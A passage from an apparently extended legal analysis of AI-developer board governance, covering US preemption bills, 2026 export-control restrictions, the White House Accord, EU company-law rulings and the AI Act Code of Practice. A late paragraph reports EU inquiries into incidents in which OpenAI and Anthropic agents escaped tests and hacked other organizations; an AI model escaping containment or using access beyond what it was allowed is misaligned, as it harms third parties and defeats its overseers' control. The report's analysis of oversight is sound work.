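These proposals would treat the hypothetical California statute requiring two safety experts differently. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably not preempt it, because electing a qualified director is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. If California instead required developers to publish how their boards manage catastrophic risk, the law would fall clearly within the bill's first area. The bill would then preempt the disclosure law, even though that law is much easier to defend under the internal affairs doctrine than the expert requirement.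 The disclosure law could survive under floor preemption if it protected the public better than the federal rule.

A state licence that depended on board qualifications would be more exposed to preemption, because the bill's audit category includes requirements to obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of releasing a model. A purchasing rule would be safer, since the bill expressly preserves state laws on government procurement of AI.

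The June draft is harder to apply. Its definition of development includes deciding whether a model meets safety thresholds before release. A developer could argue that California was regulating this decision by choosing some of the people who make it. California could answer that its statute regulates the company and leaves every decision about a model to the board. The state has the better reading, since the draft concerns acts performed on models, but the dispute could take years to resolve.

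OpenAI's proposal would do the most damage to a state board rule because it defines the forbidden state laws by the risk they address, regardless of the duty they impose. California's statute and a Delaware amendment requiring safety experts would both exist only to reduce frontier safety risks, so both would be barred. Congress would then have displaced even the chartering state's power without replacing it with a federal board rule.

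The executive branch has also tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a state law is preempted if it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the President nor the FTC can preempt state law on their own. This is right about the President, but an agency can sometimes preempt state law through a binding regulation if Congress has given it the authority. A policy statement is not a binding regulation.

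### Did the government start licensing models in June?

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Export law can treat a foreign national's access as an export even inside the United States. According to Bullock, the order in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely. He describes this as a de facto licensing regime, introduced abruptly under powers that Congress had not designed for AI. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, makes the same claim and adds that the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily.

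The claim is partly right. Export controls work through licences, and the government showed that it could take a leading model off the market, so any developer planning a release after June had reason to ask officials first.

A licensing system normally applies to every company of a certain kind, sets out what an applicant must show, and requires permission before the activity begins. In June the government acted against one company's model after release and made a request to another company, but it had published no general standard for either to meet. The White House's executive order on testing, issued earlier that month, was voluntary. King & Spalding describes it as inviting companies to submit models up to 30 days before release. The government's actions in June are more accurately called ad hoc restriction than licensing. A developer may find ad hoc restriction worse, because it cannot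 know in advance how to comply.

The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvisation with emergency orders, which would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would get a written explanation, a hearing within weeks and eventually court review.

Neither Bullock nor Americans for Responsible Innovation describes any demand about the companies' boards. The federal government does attach board conditions to some security permissions. If a foreign-owned contractor wants access to classified information, the Defense Department can require it to seat approved outside directors and form a board committee on security. Those conditions address foreign control, and none of the seven developers is foreign-owned, so the government would need a different legal basis to require safety experts on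 their boards as a condition of releasing a model.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). They include five of the seven developers, or their AI businesses, but not Microsoft or Amazon. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

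The board committee makes the accord more relevant to corporate governance than any of the bills. The committee could give directors a regular duty to examine safety, much as audit committees examine accounts. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Congress did not pass it, and a President cannot create duties for private companies by signing a document with them. No agency can fine a company for leaving the committee empty, and no exchange has to delist the company for it.

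The companies could still get into legal trouble over what they say about the accord. If Meta told users that a board committee was reviewing its models, and no such committee met, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Anthropic could face a securities fraud claim if it misled investors in the same way. A company can avoid both risks by announcing that it no longer follows the accord. To keep companies from dropping the committee, Congress would have to require it by statute, as it did with audit committees in 2002.

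## What can the European Union require of developers chartered in the United States?

The European Union cannot decide who sits on the board of a Delaware corporation, but it can set conditions for selling AI models to its roughly 450 million people. Its AI Act requires developers to manage the risks of their most capable models, and a voluntary code adds that a board committee or another independent body should oversee this risk management. EU and national laws on board membership apply only to companies registered in Europe. European countries have also had disputes similar to the one between California and Delaware.

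### The real seat theory

Germany and several other European countries long applied the law of the place where a company had its head office, even if it had registered elsewhere. Under this real seat theory, founders could not register in a lenient country and run the business from home. Other countries, such as the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, applied the law of the place of registration, as American states do.

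If American courts followed the real seat theory, California could set board rules for OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, and Delaware would lose that power over all five developers it has chartered.

The EU treaties give companies formed in one member state the right to do business in the others, which lawyers call freedom of establishment. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2019), in *Centros, California's 'Women on Boards' Statute and the Scope of Regulatory Competition*, describe three decisions in which the European Court of Justice used that right to limit the real seat theory:

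- In *Centros* (1999), Danish citizens had formed a British company to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement, and Denmark refused to register its branch. The court held that choosing the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse, so Denmark had to register the branch.
- In *Überseering* (2002), German buyers had moved a Dutch company's operations to Germany. German courts would not let it sue a German firm because it had not reincorporated in Germany. The court ordered Germany to recognize it as a Dutch company and hear its case.
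- *Inspire Art* (2003) concerned a Dutch statute similar to California's section 2115. It applied local rules, including rules on minimum capital and directors' liability, to companies that had registered abroad but did nearly all their business in the Netherlands. The Dutch government argued that the rules were minimal and treated all companies alike, but the court rejected them.

These rulings give European companies much of the protection that Delaware's judges believe the US Constitution gives American ones. But in *Überseering* the court accepted that the need to protect employees or creditors might sometimes justify a restriction by a member state.

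### Why no European Delaware appeared

Many lawyers expected *Centros* to start a competition for charters. Companies from other member states registered in England in growing numbers between 1997 and 2005, mostly to avoid minimum capital rules. The major continental countries then cut those requirements and moved some protection for creditors into insolvency law, where the country where a company operates keeps more control. The number of German companies moving to Britain fell sharply after 2006.

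Hardly any companies incorporated abroad to escape rules about their boards. Air Berlin went public as a British company in 2006, apparently to avoid having employee representatives on its board. By 2010, only 37 German companies had incorporated abroad for that reason, according to a count that Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite.

They attributed this to the purpose of European company law, which protects employees and society as well as shareholders. In their view, companies are less willing to abandon rules that express a country's social values than rules about capital. They saw California's SB 826 as an American move in the same direction and thought other states might follow.

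Their own paper cites evidence against part of this explanation. Research shows that companies used the *Societas Europaea*, an EU-wide type of company, to avoid employee representation. A German company that converts before it reaches a size threshold can keep its existing level of representation as it grows. Some companies may therefore have stayed because they had an easier way to avoid the rules, not because they accepted them.

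The paper also complicates the argument for a law requiring safety experts. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon doubted that SB 826 regulated internal affairs partly because it imposed no skill or knowledge requirements on directors, which a safety-expertise rule would do. Their main test, based on whom a law protects, would still favor California, but a company could quote the passage against the state.

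### Two board mandates that stop at the registered office

Germany requires large companies to put employee representatives on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, these representatives must hold half the seats. The size of the board rises with the workforce, from 12 seats to 16 and then 20, so a company with 25,000 employees has ten employee representatives. Shareholders keep a slight advantage because they can choose the chair if the two sides disagree on one, and the chair has a second vote to break ties.

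A 2022 EU directive on gender balance required member states to make listed companies aim for the underrepresented sex to hold at least 40% of non-executive board seats or at least 33% of all board seats by June 30, 2026. A company that misses its target must compare candidates by criteria set in advance and generally prefer the candidate of the underrepresented sex when two are equally qualified. Small and medium-sized companies are exempt.

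Neither mandate covers the board of a Delaware parent company. The German law applies only to companies formed under German law. The directive applies only to companies that have their registered office in a member state and shares on a regulated market in the EU. Alphabet meets none of these conditions. Even under the real seat theory, German law would not govern Alphabet, because its head office is in California.

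A German subsidiary with more than 2,000 employees would need employee representatives on its board, but executives and directors in California would decide when to release a model.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is chartered or has its offices. It works much like California's pork law, which regulated what farmers could sell in the state.

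The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

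Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Article 55 of the act also requires them to:

- test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the models against theft and cyberattack.

The governance duties come from the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to give developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Article 55 of the act does not mention boards.

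### What the code asks of boards and managers

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of the code's three chapters, calls for developers to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. Developers can divide the work to suit their own structure, but under the code they are presumed to comply if they follow the arrangement in this table.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
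|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Senior executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
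| Assuring the board or independent body that the safeguards are adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The board and top managers must also oversee whether the people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a safety team lacked the computing power to test a model, that would be a matter for the board. Developers also promise to encourage a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include that staff feel able to raise concerns and that developers do not retaliate against those who report dangers to the authorities.

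Separating the second and third roles is useful because an executive who wants to launch a product has a reason to play down its risks. But the arrangement doesn't guarantee that anyone on the oversight committee understands AI. It doesn't require a set number of expert or independent directors, or expressly give the committee power to stop a release.

A developer can also give the oversight role to an independent body instead of a committee of its own board. OpenAI might cite its nonprofit parent's Safety and Security Committee as such a body. Whether that committee is independent enough is debatable, since most directors may sit on both OpenAI boards.

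The code defines a company's management body as one "appointed pursuant to national law". For a Delaware corporation, that presumably means Delaware law governs how directors are chosen, and the code then assigns them tasks. This avoids almost any conflict with the internal affairs doctrine, because Delaware lets boards create committees and give them work.

### Who has signed

Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Of the seven developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI, SpaceX's AI business, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the governance duties. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, and Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) notes that it had already said it would not sign.

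Meta must still obey the act and show by means other than the code that it manages systemic risk. It could do that without a board committee if its other safeguards were good enough. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code (European Commission (2025)). A signatory that ignored the code's governance terms would lose much of the benefit of signing and invite questions about its compliance with Article 55.

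### How the Commission can enforce the act

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on August 2, 2026, and uses them through its AI Office. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026).

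The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, far more than California could have fined it under SB 826.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One group of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

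In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet.

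The companies have a plausible defense, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The Commission can also point out that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker defense than a company that did not sign the code, because signatories promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

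None of these accounts describes a question about boards. The AI Office may also lack the staff to review corporate governance in detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that considered the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Could the EU require safety experts on the board?

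The EU has used access to its market to allocate duties within AI companies and encourage board oversight, but it has not tried to choose their directors. Under the current act, the Commission could perhaps order a developer to put a committee in charge of a serious risk, since the code counts assigning responsibility as a risk mitigation. An order to elect two safety experts to its board would be much harder to justify, because neither the act nor the code mentions directors' qualifications.

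A developer could itself offer to change its board. The AI Act lets the Commission accept a company's commitments to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding. To end an investigation, OpenAI or Anthropic could promise to appoint expert directors, much as Facebook accepted a privacy committee in its settlement with the FTC.

The EU would need a new law to require experts at every developer. The Digital Services Act offers a partial model. It requires the management bodies of the largest online platforms and search engines to review their company's approach to risk at least once a year. Legislators could add a similar duty to the AI Act and also require relevant expertise.

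A Delaware corporation would have few legal grounds for resisting EU requirements. The US Constitution does not bind the EU, and the *Centros* ruling protects only companies formed in a member state. The company could also comply without breaking Delaware law.

The political risk is greater. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a demand for seats on their boards would give him a stronger complaint. A developer could also delay releasing its models in Europe, though it would lose revenue.

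The drafters of an EU law on AI developers' boards would have to specify which company's board it covered. Meta provides Facebook in Europe through an Irish subsidiary, so the duties in the Digital Services Act fall on that subsidiary's management. If an AI law also applied to the subsidiary, Meta could put two safety experts on the board in Dublin and leave the one in California unchanged.
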